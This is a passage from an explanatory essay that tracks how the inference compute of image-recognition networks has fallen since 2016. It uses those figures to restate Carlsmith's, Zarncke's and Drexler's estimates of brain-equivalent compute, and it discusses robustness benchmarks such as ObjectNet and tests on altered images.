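| LSNet-B | March 2025 | 1.3 | 80.3% | 224 | None |
| LSNet-B, distilled | March 2025 | 1.3 | 81.6% | 224 | Distillation |

The inference compute needed for a given accuracy fell by more than a factor of ten between 2016 and 2019, and has barely changed since. MobileNetV4-Conv-M uses the same compute as EfficientNet-B2 and is marginally less accurate. LSNet-B uses 30% more compute than EfficientNet-B2 and is 0.2 percentage points more accurate. Even when trained with distillation, LSNet-B only matches the accuracy of NoisyStudent-B1, an EfficientNet-B1 trained with extra photographs in 2019 that uses about half as much compute.

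### How designers lowered the cost

The largest single reduction in compute came from changing how a network performs convolution, the operation that accounts for most of its arithmetic. Each layer holds a stack of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing where some feature appears in the image. To compute one number in an output channel, an ordinary convolution takes a small K × K square of values from every input channel, multiplies each value by a learned weight, and adds up the products. With M input channels and N output channels, it performs K² × M × N multiply-accumulates at each position in the grid.

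A depthwise separable convolution does the job in two steps. It first filters each input channel separately, which takes K² × M multiply-accumulates, and then mixes the channels at each single position, which takes M × N. Its cost relative to an ordinary convolution is:

**(K² × M + M × N) / (K² × M × N) = 1/N + 1/K²**

For 3 × 3 squares and 256 output channels, the ratio is 1/256 + 1/9, or 0.115, an 8.7-fold reduction. If there are also 256 input channels, the count at each position falls from 589,824 to 67,840. The mixing step accounts for 65,536 of these, which the method does not reduce. Designers could make this saving only once, and with 3 × 3 squares it cannot exceed a factor of nine.

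MobileNetV1 brought the method to phones in 2017 and reached 70.6% top-1 accuracy with 569 million multiply-accumulates. According to *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics*, MobileNetV2 then reached 72.0% with 300 million, and MobileNetV3-Large reached 75.2% with 219 million. EfficientNet's main building block comes from MobileNetV2.

Tan and Le also saved compute by increasing their networks' depth (the number of layers), width (the size of each layer) and image resolution in fixed proportions. Doubling the depth doubles the compute, while doubling either the width or the resolution quadruples it. For each doubling of compute, their rule multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15. They tested it by enlarging EfficientNet-B0 to between 1.8 and 1.9 billion multiply-accumulates in four ways. Increasing only depth gave 79.0% accuracy, only width 78.9%,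 and only resolution 79.1%, but increasing all three together gave 81.1%. EfficientNet-B1, which follows the same rule, reaches 79.1% with 0.70 billion multiply-accumulates, well under half of what the resolution-only network needed for the same accuracy.

The automated search that produced B0 scored each candidate as its accuracy multiplied by (FLOPs / target)^−0.07, with a target of 400 million. Doubling a network's FLOPs lowers this score by about 5%, so a network that uses twice as many FLOPs as one with 77% accuracy has to be about 81% accurate to tie with it. An earlier search over the same designs had used running time on a phone, but Tan and Le chose FLOPs because they were not aiming at any particular device.

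Better training can also reduce inference compute, because it lets a network that uses less of it reach the target. ResNet-50, a design from 2015, uses 4.1 billion multiply-accumulates per image however it is trained. Tan and Le list its accuracy as 76.0%. Wang and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs and got 78.8%. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) got 80.4% from the unchanged architecture with a longer and more demanding training procedure, without extra data or distillation. That is slightly better than Inception-v4, with less than a third of the compute. The architecture was available in 2016, but nobody knew how to train it that well.

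Qin and colleagues did the same for the older MobileNets. Modern training raised MobileNetV1's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points to 74.0%, but MobileNetV3's by only 0.3 points to 75.5%. The gap shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5, so about two thirds of MobileNetV3's original lead came from better training rather than its newer design. MobileNetV3 still needs less than half the compute of MobileNetV1.

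Distillation reduces inference compute by about as much as several years of recent architecture work. Wang and colleagues used a teacher network with 82.9% accuracy to raise LSNet-S from 77.8% to 79.0%. Interpolating between the undistilled LSNet-S and LSNet-B suggests that reaching 79.0% without distillation would take about 0.8 billion multiply-accumulates instead of 0.5 billion.

The gains in *MobileNetV4* are larger. The distilled Conv-M reaches 82.7% with 1.0 billion, almost equal to the undistilled Conv-L, which reaches 82.9% with 5.9 billion. In experiments on Conv-L, three changes to training produced such gains. Copying the teacher's answers on altered versions of the ImageNet photographs raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.4%. Adding 130 million images from JFT, a Google collection, gave the smallest gain, raising it to 84.9%, and training for five times as many epochs raised it to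 85.9%.

Pruning removes weights or channels that contribute little to the network's output. Its effect on C is hard to establish, because its advocates often report network size rather than the number of operations, and accept some loss of accuracy. Carlsmith cites a compressed network 22 times smaller than Inception-v3 and 4 times smaller than MobileNetV1, but its accuracy was 4.6% to 7% lower. He expected smaller gains from pruning EfficientNet-B2, whose designers had already minimised its FLOPs.

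He also noted that his mechanistic estimate counts no computation for a synapse while no signal arrives, so a consistent count for a network would skip every multiplication by zero. The chip maker Cerebras suggests that these make up 50% to 98% of multiplications on ordinary hardware. Skipping them would make C between 2 and 50 times lower.

The saving for EfficientNet-B2 is probably far smaller. In many networks, the zeros come from a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. EfficientNet instead uses SiLU, which turns most negative values into small nonzero numbers.

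Lower precision reduces the resources each operation needs, but not the number of operations. The survey *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) reports that storing weights as 8-bit integers makes a network four times smaller and reduces accuracy by less than 1%. Combined with pruning, it reduces size by 87%, energy use by 76% and accuracy by 3.5%. FLOPs are a poor measure of this kind of progress. If only floating-point operations counted, C would be zero for a network that runs entirely on integers. It is sensible to count each integer multiplication as if it were a floating-point one, although the count then misses the resources saved by lower precision.

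### Testing the trend after 2019

Anyone can now check whether Hernandez and Brown's two inference rates have held. May 2019 to December 2026 is 91 months, enough for six halvings if compute halves every 15 months, or seven if it halves every 13. If the trend had continued from EfficientNet-B2's 1e9 operations per image, a network of the same accuracy would now need between 0.8e7 and 1.5e7 operations.

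Real networks use far more compute than the predicted budget. The smallest distilled MobileNetV4 uses 0.2 billion multiply-accumulates, at least 13 times that budget, and its accuracy is 75.5%.

Comparing EfficientNet with EfficientViT helps show how far inference compute has fallen. EfficientViT has some of the lowest operation counts among the models *MobileNetV4* compares. Neither family was trained with extra data or distillation. The EfficientNet operation counts below are interpolated on a logarithmic scale between neighbouring EfficientNet models.

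| Top-1 accuracy | EfficientNet, 2019 (billions) | EfficientViT, 2023 (billions) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.4% | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1.6-fold |
| 82.7% | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.8-fold |
| 83.5% | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.2-fold |

Over roughly four years, the reductions in the table work out to a halving every six years in the first row and every three and a half years in the last. This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that measured progress is faster at harder targets. But even the fastest of these rates is about three times slower than a halving every 13 months.

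If EfficientViT's 1.6-fold saving also holds at 80.1% accuracy, matching EfficientNet-B2 takes about 0.65 billion multiply-accumulates. Allowing distillation and extra data lowers this only a little, to about 0.55 billion, based on interpolating between the distilled MobileNetV4 networks at 75.5% and 82.7%. The best real networks therefore need roughly 40 to 80 times as much compute as the old trend predicts.

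Some less familiar network may well use less compute than any of these, but it would have to use dozens of times less for the trend to have continued. The time since LSNet doesn't explain the gap either. If progress had returned to the old pace as soon as Wang and colleagues published in March 2025, inference compute would have fallen by only another factor of three by December 2026.

The slowdown is real, though the earlier pace was probably never a steady rate. ResNet and Inception were designed mainly to raise accuracy, whereas Tan and Le were trying to use as few FLOPs as possible and could combine separable convolution, balanced scaling and automated search in a single network. Much of the 13-fold fall between Inception-v4 and EfficientNet-B2 came from applying these techniques to an accuracy that earlier designers had reached with little regard for compute. Extending a line through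 these two points for seven years assumes that engineers would keep finding savings of the same size.

### Why designers turned to speed

Another reason for the slowdown is that many designers stopped trying to minimise FLOPs. People who build networks for phones care about how long an answer takes, which the number of operations doesn't reliably predict.

Qin and colleagues explain why with the roofline model, a simple way to predict the running time of each layer:

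**time = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / peak bytes per second)**

A processor can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower activity determines the total time. On a chip with modest computing power, such as a phone's main processor, arithmetic is often the bottleneck, and fewer operations mean a faster answer. Specialised AI chips have far more computing power but not proportionally faster memory. On these chips, fetching data is the bottleneck for many layers, and removing operations from those layers saves no time. Designers can even add operations with almost no extra time, which is why MobileNetV4 has large, compute-heavy convolutions in its first layers.

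Depthwise convolution, the method that did most to lower C, makes poor use of the newest chips because it saves arithmetic by performing very few operations on each value it fetches.

A model that uses fewer operations can still run more slowly. EfficientViT-B1 uses half as many multiply-accumulates as MobileNetV4-Conv-M and is nearly as accurate, but it takes 2.4 milliseconds per image on an iPhone 13, compared with 1.1 for MobileNetV4-Conv-M. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that EfficientViT reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations, but say they chose speed across many devices over a lower operation count. In one experiment, they shrank part of the data used by the attention layers, which removed only 3% of the operations but cut running time on a Samsung phone by about a fifth.

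The same trade appears in EfficientFormer-L1, another network for phones. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* reports that EfficientFormer-L1 and a widened MobileNetV2 both run in 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12, with accuracies of 79.2% and 74.7% respectively. EfficientFormer-L1 uses 1.3 billion multiply-accumulates, more than twice the older network's 0.59 billion. It is clear progress when measured by speed, but a worse result in operations than EfficientNet-B1 achieved in 2019.

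*Beyond MACs* (2026), whose title refers to multiply-accumulates, also prioritizes speed. It examines how efficiently real hardware runs depthwise convolution, attention and other common components, and uses the results to design a family of networks called LowFormer. It reports that LowFormer balances speed and accuracy better than competing networks on a graphics processor, a small computer for robots and a phone-type processor. It also studies fusing the two steps of a separable convolution back into an ordinary one, which gives up the saving in arithmetic but could use the chip better.

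Neglect can't fully explain the flat record since 2019, because researchers still report FLOPs. Wang and colleagues list them for every network they compare, and present low compute as one of LSNet's strengths. If an easy tenfold reduction were still available at 80% accuracy, someone competing on those tables would probably have found it. Still, no one seems to have repeated Tan and Le's search with 2026 methods, trading accuracy against FLOPs alone. The flat record is therefore good evidence of how much compute existing networks need, but much weaker evidence of the minimum the task requires.

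For a functional estimate, taking C from an existing network is safer than taking it from a trend. At EfficientNet-B2's accuracy, this gives 0.5 to 1 billion multiply-accumulates per image, or 1e9 to 2e9 FLOPs if each multiply-accumulate counts as two. Carlsmith's original 1e9 is at the bottom of this range because progress since 2019 has only about offset the factor of two by which he undercounted.

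## Restating an estimate for another year

Carlsmith published his visual-cortex estimate in 2020, using a network from 2019. The simplest way to restate it for another year is to keep his r, k and f and replace C with the compute of a network from that year. E then changes by the same factor as C.

### Changing only the network

ResNet-152, from 2015, uses about 1e10 FLOPs per image, ten times as many as EfficientNet-B2. At ten images a second, that is 1e11 FLOP/s. In the low case, multiplying by a k of 10 gives 1e12 FLOP/s, and dividing by a brain fraction of 0.1% to 1% gives 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s, compared with Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e14. The other two cases also rise tenfold. Because ResNet-152 is slightly less accurate than EfficientNet-B2, the tenfold rise is a slight underestimate.

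Moving the estimate forward to 2026 changes it much less. In *CPUBone*, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) designed networks for ordinary computer processors, where a low operation count helps because few operations can run in parallel. Their CPUBone-B2 still needs 1.35 billion multiply-accumulates for 80.3% top-1 accuracy. Of the rivals they list at about this accuracy, EfficientFormerV2-S2 needs the fewest, 1.25 billion for 80.4%, and *Beyond MACs* gives the same figures. EfficientNet-B2 needed only 1.0 billion for 80.1% in 2019. None of these networks used distillation.

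With distillation, the required compute does fall. *GhostNetV3* (2024) improves the training of small networks without changing the architecture used for inference. Its largest model learns partly from a teacher model with 86.5% accuracy. During training it also has extra parallel branches, which its designers merge into single convolutions before use, so they add no inference compute. The model reaches 80.4% top-1 and 95.2% top-5 accuracy with 0.4 billion operations per image, while its predecessor, GhostNetV2, reached only 77.8% top-1 with the same compute. GhostNetV3 needs less compute than the MobileNetV4, LSNet and EfficientViT models at this accuracy, which makes it the best candidate for a 2026 value of C.

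The table keeps k at 10, 100 and 1,000 and, like Carlsmith, counts a multiply-accumulate as one FLOP.

| Network | Year | C (FLOPs per image) | Low case (FLOP/s) | Middle case (FLOP/s) | High case (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 1e10 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e16–1e17 | 3e17–3e18 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2019 | 1e9 | 1e13–1e14 | 1e15–1e16 | 3e16–3e17 |
| GhostNetV3, distilled | 2024 | 4e8 | 4e12–4e13 | 4e14–4e15 | 1e16–1e17 |
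| CPUBone-B2 | 2026 | 1.4e9 | 1.4e13–1.4e14 | 1.4e15–1.4e16 | 5e16–5e17 |

On a strict count, GhostNetV3 uses 8e8 FLOPs per image, and the middle case becomes 8e14 to 8e15 FLOP/s. Updating the network and correcting the counting together therefore lower Carlsmith's 2020 figures by only a fifth.

### Why k changes with the network

This calculation is mistaken because Carlsmith's k is a ratio to EfficientNet-B2's compute. It can't stay at 100 for a different network unless the compute needed for human-level recognition happens to change by the same factor.

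If T is the number of FLOPs per image that fully human-level recognition would take, then k = T / C, and the formula becomes:

**E = C × r × (T / C) / f = T × r / f**

In the middle case, T is BiT-L's compute, about 1e11 FLOPs per image. Holding T at that value gives very different results from holding k at 100:

| Network | C (FLOPs per image) | Middle case with k = 100 (FLOP/s) | k needed to reach T = 1e11 | Middle case with T = 1e11 (FLOP/s) |
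|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1e10 | 1e16–1e17 | 10 | 1e15–1e16 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1e9 | 1e15–1e16 | 100 | 1e15–1e16 |
| GhostNetV3, distilled | 4e8 | 4e14–4e15 | 250 | 1e15–1e16 |

With k corrected, the estimate falls only when T does. If a network as robust as BiT-L ran on 1e10 FLOPs per image, the middle case would fall to 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s, regardless of how much compute the most efficient ImageNet networks needed by then.

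The high case works the same way, with T at 1e12. The low case differs because its k corrects only for image size. Carlsmith compared the roughly 1 million nerve fibres leaving the eye with the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical network's input (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and assumed that compute grows in proportion to the input. The ratio is about 7, which he rounded to 10. But EfficientNet-B2 takes images 260 pixels wide, so its ratio is about 5, while GhostNetV3's is about 7. With these values, switching from EfficientNet-B2 to GhostNetV3 lowers the low case by a factor of 1.9 rather than 2.5.

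Some of the compute savings on low-compute networks probably carry over to robust ones, since distillation and separable convolutions are not specific to small models. The correct restatement would then lie between the two versions, but ImageNet results alone can't show where.

Other methods could lower T more directly. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, a system that examines only selected regions of an image in full detail. It takes a quick look at the scene, picks a region to examine closely, adds what it finds to a running internal summary, and then decides whether to look again or stop. On seven image-recognition benchmarks, this cut inference compute by a factor of 4 to 8 without loss of accuracy. For recognising signs in road scenes, where most of the picture is irrelevant,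 it cut compute by a factor of 28.

These savings are relative to conventional models that process every pixel, and they are largest for large models and complicated scenes, so dividing GhostNetV3's compute by 28 would be a mistake. But AdaptiveNN does weaken the argument for a k of 10 in the low case, because its compute depends on how many regions it examines, not on the image's size.

Holding k fixed shows what the same recipe would have produced with another year's software, which is useful for comparing published estimates or finding out how much of an old figure came from an inefficient network. Holding T fixed, and changing it only when robust vision takes less compute, is the right way to estimate how much compute would now be enough to match the brain. This method can't always be applied to earlier years, because nobody could have said what T was in 2015, when no network was as robust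 as BiT-L. The range of 1e15 to 1e16 beside ResNet-152 combines a 2015 network with a 2020 target.

### How large the software correction is

From Inception-v4 in 2016 to GhostNetV3 in 2024, C fell by a factor of about 33, or one and a half orders of magnitude. This is the largest correction that networks of this accuracy support, even with k fixed. Carlsmith's range, from the bottom of his low case to the top of his high case, covers four and a half orders of magnitude, about two from k and two and a half from f. The number of neurons in the visual cortex alone is uncertain by a factor of ten in his estimate, as much as the difference in C between ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B2.

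The choice of task also affects the estimate more than the choice of year. Carlsmith notes that EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, uses about 3e11 FLOPs per image. That is 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2 uses, although both networks were designed to be efficient.

An outdated network biases the estimate in a known direction, and anyone with a list of newer networks can correct the bias in a few minutes, which nobody can do for f. If the software correction were instead one more independent source of error, it would raise the total uncertainty only from 4.5 orders of magnitude to about 4.7. Independent errors on a logarithmic scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here √(4.5² + 1.5²).

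The correction matters more to people who have already settled on values for k and f. For someone who accepts the middle case, the range spans only a factor of ten, and replacing a 2016 network with a 2024 one at the same k would shift the whole range by more than that.

### Zarncke's estimate

Gunnar Zarncke made a similar comparison in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, which he describes as playing with rough numbers. His network is CoAtNet-7, a very large Google model from 2021 that uses 2.6e12 FLOPs per image. He compares it with V1 alone, which he puts at 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 0.33%. He also assumes ten images a second and makes no allowance for the network falling short of human vision, so k is 1:

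**E = 2.6e12 × 10 × 1 / 0.0033 = 8e15 FLOP/s**

He gives V1's share of the brain by volume too, as 1%. Using that for f would lower the estimate to 2.6e15.

Zarncke's result lies inside Carlsmith's middle range because two differences between their estimates happen to offset each other, so it does not independently confirm that range. Zarncke's network uses 26 times as much compute as BiT-L, and his brain fraction is 3 to 33 times as large as the one in Carlsmith's middle case.

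In the post, Zarncke also estimates the brain's computing power for learning. He scales CoAtNet-7's training compute of 2e23 FLOPs up to the whole brain, spreads it over 18 years of life, and reports 5e16 FLOP/s. His inputs give about 1.1e17 FLOP/s, about twice the figure he reports.

Putting EfficientNet-B2 into his formula lowers the whole-brain estimate from 8e15 to 3e12 FLOP/s, and GhostNetV3 lowers it to 1.2e12. Very little of this drop comes from algorithmic progress. CoAtNet-7 classifies about 91% of ImageNet photographs correctly on its first guess, compared with 80% for the other two, and most of its extra compute goes toward that accuracy. Restating the estimate for another year would require a network from that year with 91% accuracy, and there wasn't one in 2019. If the target is instead CoAtNet-7, T is 2.6e12, EfficientNet-B2 needs a k of 2,600, and the estimate stays at 8e15.

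A top-5 score of about 95% is enough to match the one person whose ImageNet score Carlsmith used. Zarncke's estimate therefore includes computing power for accuracy that people may not have. It also leaves out human abilities, several of which he lists. The eye has 120 million rods, but the network's input is only a quarter of a million pixels. People also assemble a scene from the blurred fragments that eye movements produce, build something like a three-dimensional model of it, and follow actions over time. He noticed these problems only after collecting most of his data, and concluded that no existing algorithm really covers a region of the brain.

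Only the objection about resolution comes with numbers. Carlsmith's comparison with nerve fibres suits V1 better than a count of rods, because the retina condenses its signals before sending them to the brain. CoAtNet-7 takes in 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or about 790,000 values, so a million fibres would require a k of only 1.3, which puts the estimate at 1e16 FLOP/s. There are about 460 rods per pixel, and a k of 460 would raise the estimate to nearly 4e18 FLOP/s. The other objections could also raise the 1e16 estimate a lot, but Zarncke had no way to say by how much.

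### Drexler's speech and translation figures

Drexler's estimates come from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He wanted to know whether a machine that performs 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, has more raw capacity than a brain. For each task, he compared what share of the machine's capacity and what share of the brain's capacity it uses.

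| Task | Machine's compute (FLOP/s) | Assumed share of the brain | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Classifying ten images a second | 1e10 | 0.1% | 1e13 |

The formula has no k here because Drexler defines the brain's share differently. He asks how much of the brain's current activity it would take to do the machine's task, with all the machine's limitations, while Carlsmith asks how much goes into the fuller human version. Dividing f by k converts Carlsmith's numbers to Drexler's definition, and in Carlsmith's middle case gives a share between one part in 100,000 and one part in a million. Drexler assumes one part in 1,000 for image classification, and thinks it would be hard to argue for less. Both start from 1e10 FLOP/s for ten images a second, so the difference in shares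 accounts for the entire gap between Drexler's 1e13 FLOP/s and Carlsmith's 1e15 to 1e16.

Drexler's estimates are easier to restate because they have no k to cancel a change in compute. If a newer system transcribes speech equally well with a tenth of the compute, the share of the brain assigned to the task stays the same and the estimate falls from 1e12 to 1e11 FLOP/s. The same reduction for translation would lower that estimate from 1e13 to 1e12 FLOP/s.

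The weak point is scaling up from such a narrow task. The calculation assumes that a machine could do the rest of the brain's work just as efficiently, which becomes harder to believe if engineers cut the compute needed for transcription tenfold and improve nothing else. For the speech comparison to imply a brain of 1e15 FLOP/s, transcription would have to take only a millionth of the brain's activity, and Drexler considers fractions like that implausible. With the more efficient system, the fraction would be a ten-millionth, so his argument seems to get stronger as software improves, but only if transcription is still a fair sample of what brains do.

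Drexler took his speech figure from a 2015 paper and his translation figure from a 2016 one, so anyone who measured algorithmic progress from 2019, when his report was published, would miss three or four years of it.

### What to record with an estimate

A reader can restate a functional estimate only if its author has written down:

- **Network:** its name, the image size or other input it takes, and whether its training used distillation or extra data.
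- **Year:** when the network appeared, as well as when the author made the estimate.
- **Accuracy:** the score, the test, and how many passes through the network it took.
- **Counting convention:** whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one FLOP or two.
- **k:** its value, and the more capable network or human ability that it stands for.
- **f:** its value, the part of the brain it refers to, and whether it is a share of neurons, volume or activity.

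## How the cost changes when machines must match human vision more fully

More efficient networks lower C, but a harder standard for matching human vision raises k. Carlsmith gives two examples of how much more compute a harder standard can require. BiT-L uses about 100 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, and EfficientDet-D7, which locates objects as well as naming them, uses about 300 times as much. BiT-L is a very wide version of ResNet-152 that Google trained on about 300 million photographs. It reached 80% top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs on which many ImageNet networks do poorly, and improved on the previous best result by 25%.

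BiT-L does the same task as EfficientNet-B2 under harder conditions, so using it as the standard raises only k. EfficientDet-D7 does a broader task, which presumably uses more of the brain, so f should rise along with k.

### What the harder tests measure

Photographs on the web tend to show chairs upright, from the front, in rooms where chairs belong. A network can score well on ImageNet by relying on such regularities. To remove them, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) had crowdsourced workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle all chosen at random. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its terms of use forbid tuning networks on the photographs. Networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018 did 40–45% worse on the shared categories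 than on ImageNet.

Unusual poses explain only part of that drop. Many of the photographs show several objects, but *ObjectNet* counts only one as correct. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that networks did 20–30% better when given only the part of the picture containing the object. They still did at least 15% worse than on ImageNet.

The human score on ObjectNet is less clear. With rare exceptions, people have no trouble naming the objects, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). But *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) still left measuring human performance to future research. BiT-L's 80% is clear progress, but without a firm human score, it doesn't show how much more compute a network would need to match people.

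Tests with altered images offer a more direct comparison. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets contained sketches, silhouettes, outlines, pictures redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve contained photographs with changes such as added noise, blur, rotation or reduced contrast. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose among 16 everyday categories such as dog and chair. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's finer categories into the same 16.

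The short viewing time suits a functional estimate because the r of ten images a second also describes recognition at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might score higher if they had longer to look. Using that higher score as the standard would also require a lower r, because people would be processing fewer images a second.

### Networks caught up on altered images

At the time of Carlsmith's report, people were still well ahead of machines on most such tests. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), people had a median accuracy of 73.8% on altered images, compared with 52.4% for GoogLeNet, 47.6% for AlexNet and 46.4% for ResNet-50, the newest of the three networks.

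A year later, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks matched or exceeded people on most of their 17 test sets. ViT-L, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million photographs, averaged 73.3%, above the human average. Noisy Student, a greatly enlarged EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra photographs, reached 82.9%, far above the human average. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 70.8%, close to the human level.

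*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) applied the same tests to a much larger network, ViT-22B. One version was more accurate on altered images than any network tested before it, and another came closest to the pattern of human accuracy across the tests. When a picture combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, people go by shape 96% of the time, ViT-22B 87%, and most other networks only 20–30%.

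That network divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches and applies about 22 billion weights to each, so one image takes about 5.6e12 multiply-accumulates. This is 5,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2 needs, well above the factor of 1,000 in Carlsmith's high case.

These results are open to doubt because the huge web collections used to train some networks may have included similar distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore uses new distortions, with 11,400 human trials for comparison. The best models matched or exceeded even the best human observers, so people no longer lead the best networks at recognising distorted pictures at a glance.

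Networks still make different mistakes from people. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, which asks whether two observers get the same pictures right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict:

**error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree about 90.5% of the time even if their errors are independent. Error consistency measures agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, so theirs would be zero. Noisy Student was the most accurate network on altered images, but its error consistency with people was only 0.17, about the same as AlexNet's. CLIP had the highest, at 0.28. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) still found that no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with each other.

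Carlsmith argues that differences in mistakes don't matter for k, because a machine can do the task as well as a person without making the same ones. That seems right for average accuracy, but it is less convincing when a network does very well on some distortions and fails badly on others. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* describes human performance declining slowly and steadily as pictures get worse. A machine without this stability would be a poor substitute for human vision, even if its average accuracy were higher.

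Some apparent differences also come from how researchers choose the pictures. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small cut lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points but machine recognition by only 14, which suggested that people use visual features that machines lack. But when researchers chose the crops based on where a network failed, the network's recognition dropped more than people's did. Tests designed around networks' weaknesses, such as ObjectNet and most altered-image sets, may similarly make k look too high.

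A larger model does not always behave more like a person. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found no clear relation between the size of their language component and their reliance on shape. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, was among the least reliant on shape.

### Robust recognition in smaller networks

High robustness first drew attention in very large networks, but some much smaller ones have it too. The accuracies below are averages over Geirhos and colleagues' 17 sets. The compute figures are for 224-pixel images. For the wider ResNets and the transformers, they are estimates based on the networks' dimensions. For example, making every layer of a ResNet four times as wide multiplies its compute by about 16. BiT-M has the same design as BiT-L but was trained on fewer photographs.

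| Network | Training photographs | Multiply-accumulates per image (billions) | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 0.77 | 43.4% |
| ShuffleNet v2, half width | 1.3 million | 0.04 | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 4.1 | 55.9% |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 | 14 million | 4.1 | 65.4% |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 4.1 | 67.7% |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50, three times as wide | 14 million | 37 | 67.9% |
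| BiT-M, ResNet-152, four times as wide | 14 million | 180 | 68.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 4.4 | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 60 | 73.3% |

CLIP is more accurate than the largest BiT-M and uses about 40 times less compute. SWSL, a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million loosely labelled pictures, is only about one percentage point less accurate than the largest BiT-M and uses over 40 times less compute.

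Most of this reduction in compute comes from the training data. Training ResNet-50 on 940 million photographs instead of 1.3 million raised its accuracy by 11.8 points without adding any operations per image. The largest BiT-M network uses more than 40 times as much compute as the smallest but is only 3.4 points more accurate. Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 52 networks and found a strong effect of training set size, but no significant overall difference between transformers and convolutional networks. They did not include network size as a separate variable, so the regression doesn't show how much robustness improves with extra inference compute.

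In the table, the half-width ShuffleNet v2 of 2018 slightly exceeds AlexNet's accuracy on altered images with 19 times less compute. At this low level of robustness, the compute needed halved roughly every 16 or 17 months over nearly six years, close to the 15 months that Hernandez and Brown found for ordinary photographs. Designers therefore did not save compute by giving up robustness, at least at this level.

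The same calculation would be misleading at the top of the table, because the largest BiT-M network was never necessary for this level of robustness. SWSL, which also dates from 2019, had already come within about a point of it. BiT appeared in late 2019 and CLIP in early 2021, so a 40-fold reduction would imply a halving every two or three months, but the comparison is weak evidence of how fast algorithms improved.

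Distillation could in principle transfer the robustness of a very large network to a small one. ViT-B has about 250 times fewer weights than ViT-22B, but it reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with ViT-22B as its teacher. A similar network trained without that teacher reached 86.6%. The experiment measured only ImageNet accuracy, so it doesn't show whether ViT-B also became more robust.

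In a smaller experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all the ImageNet training photographs and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CLIP's answers. In one version, a form of distillation, the ResNet-50 learned CLIP's full set of probabilities, but it became no more robust than a ResNet-50 trained on the usual labels. A student may need a wide range of training pictures as well as a robust teacher. GhostNetV3's low compute depends partly on distillation, so it may not keep its advantage on altered images.

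ObjectNet may also be more demanding than the altered images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, accuracy on ObjectNet rose significantly between a 4-billion-parameter network and ViT-22B, even though ImageNet accuracy had stopped improving. CLIP's result therefore doesn't by itself justify replacing BiT-L's compute in Carlsmith's middle case, which is based on ObjectNet.

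Locating objects also takes less compute than it used to. According to its designers' figures, which Carlsmith quotes, EfficientDet-D7 uses 13 times fewer FLOPs than the previous best detector and is slightly more accurate. Had Carlsmith compared the earlier detector with EfficientNet-B2, the ratio of their compute would have been about 4,000 instead of 300.

### Vision beyond naming objects

All of these comparisons leave out most of what people use their eyes for. The vision scientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that she considers naming the main object in a picture a tiny part of vision (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020*, 2020). People also perceive a three-dimensional space they can move through, and the materials, positions and possible uses of the objects in it. She guesses that recognition builds on this perception. A machine that did all of this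 would probably need more computing power than an image classifier.

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording gave a similar account in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019). Someone looking at a water bottle also wants to know whether they can grasp it, and where. He thinks the full set of questions vision must answer depends on what the rest of the brain needs from it, so nobody can define the set in advance.

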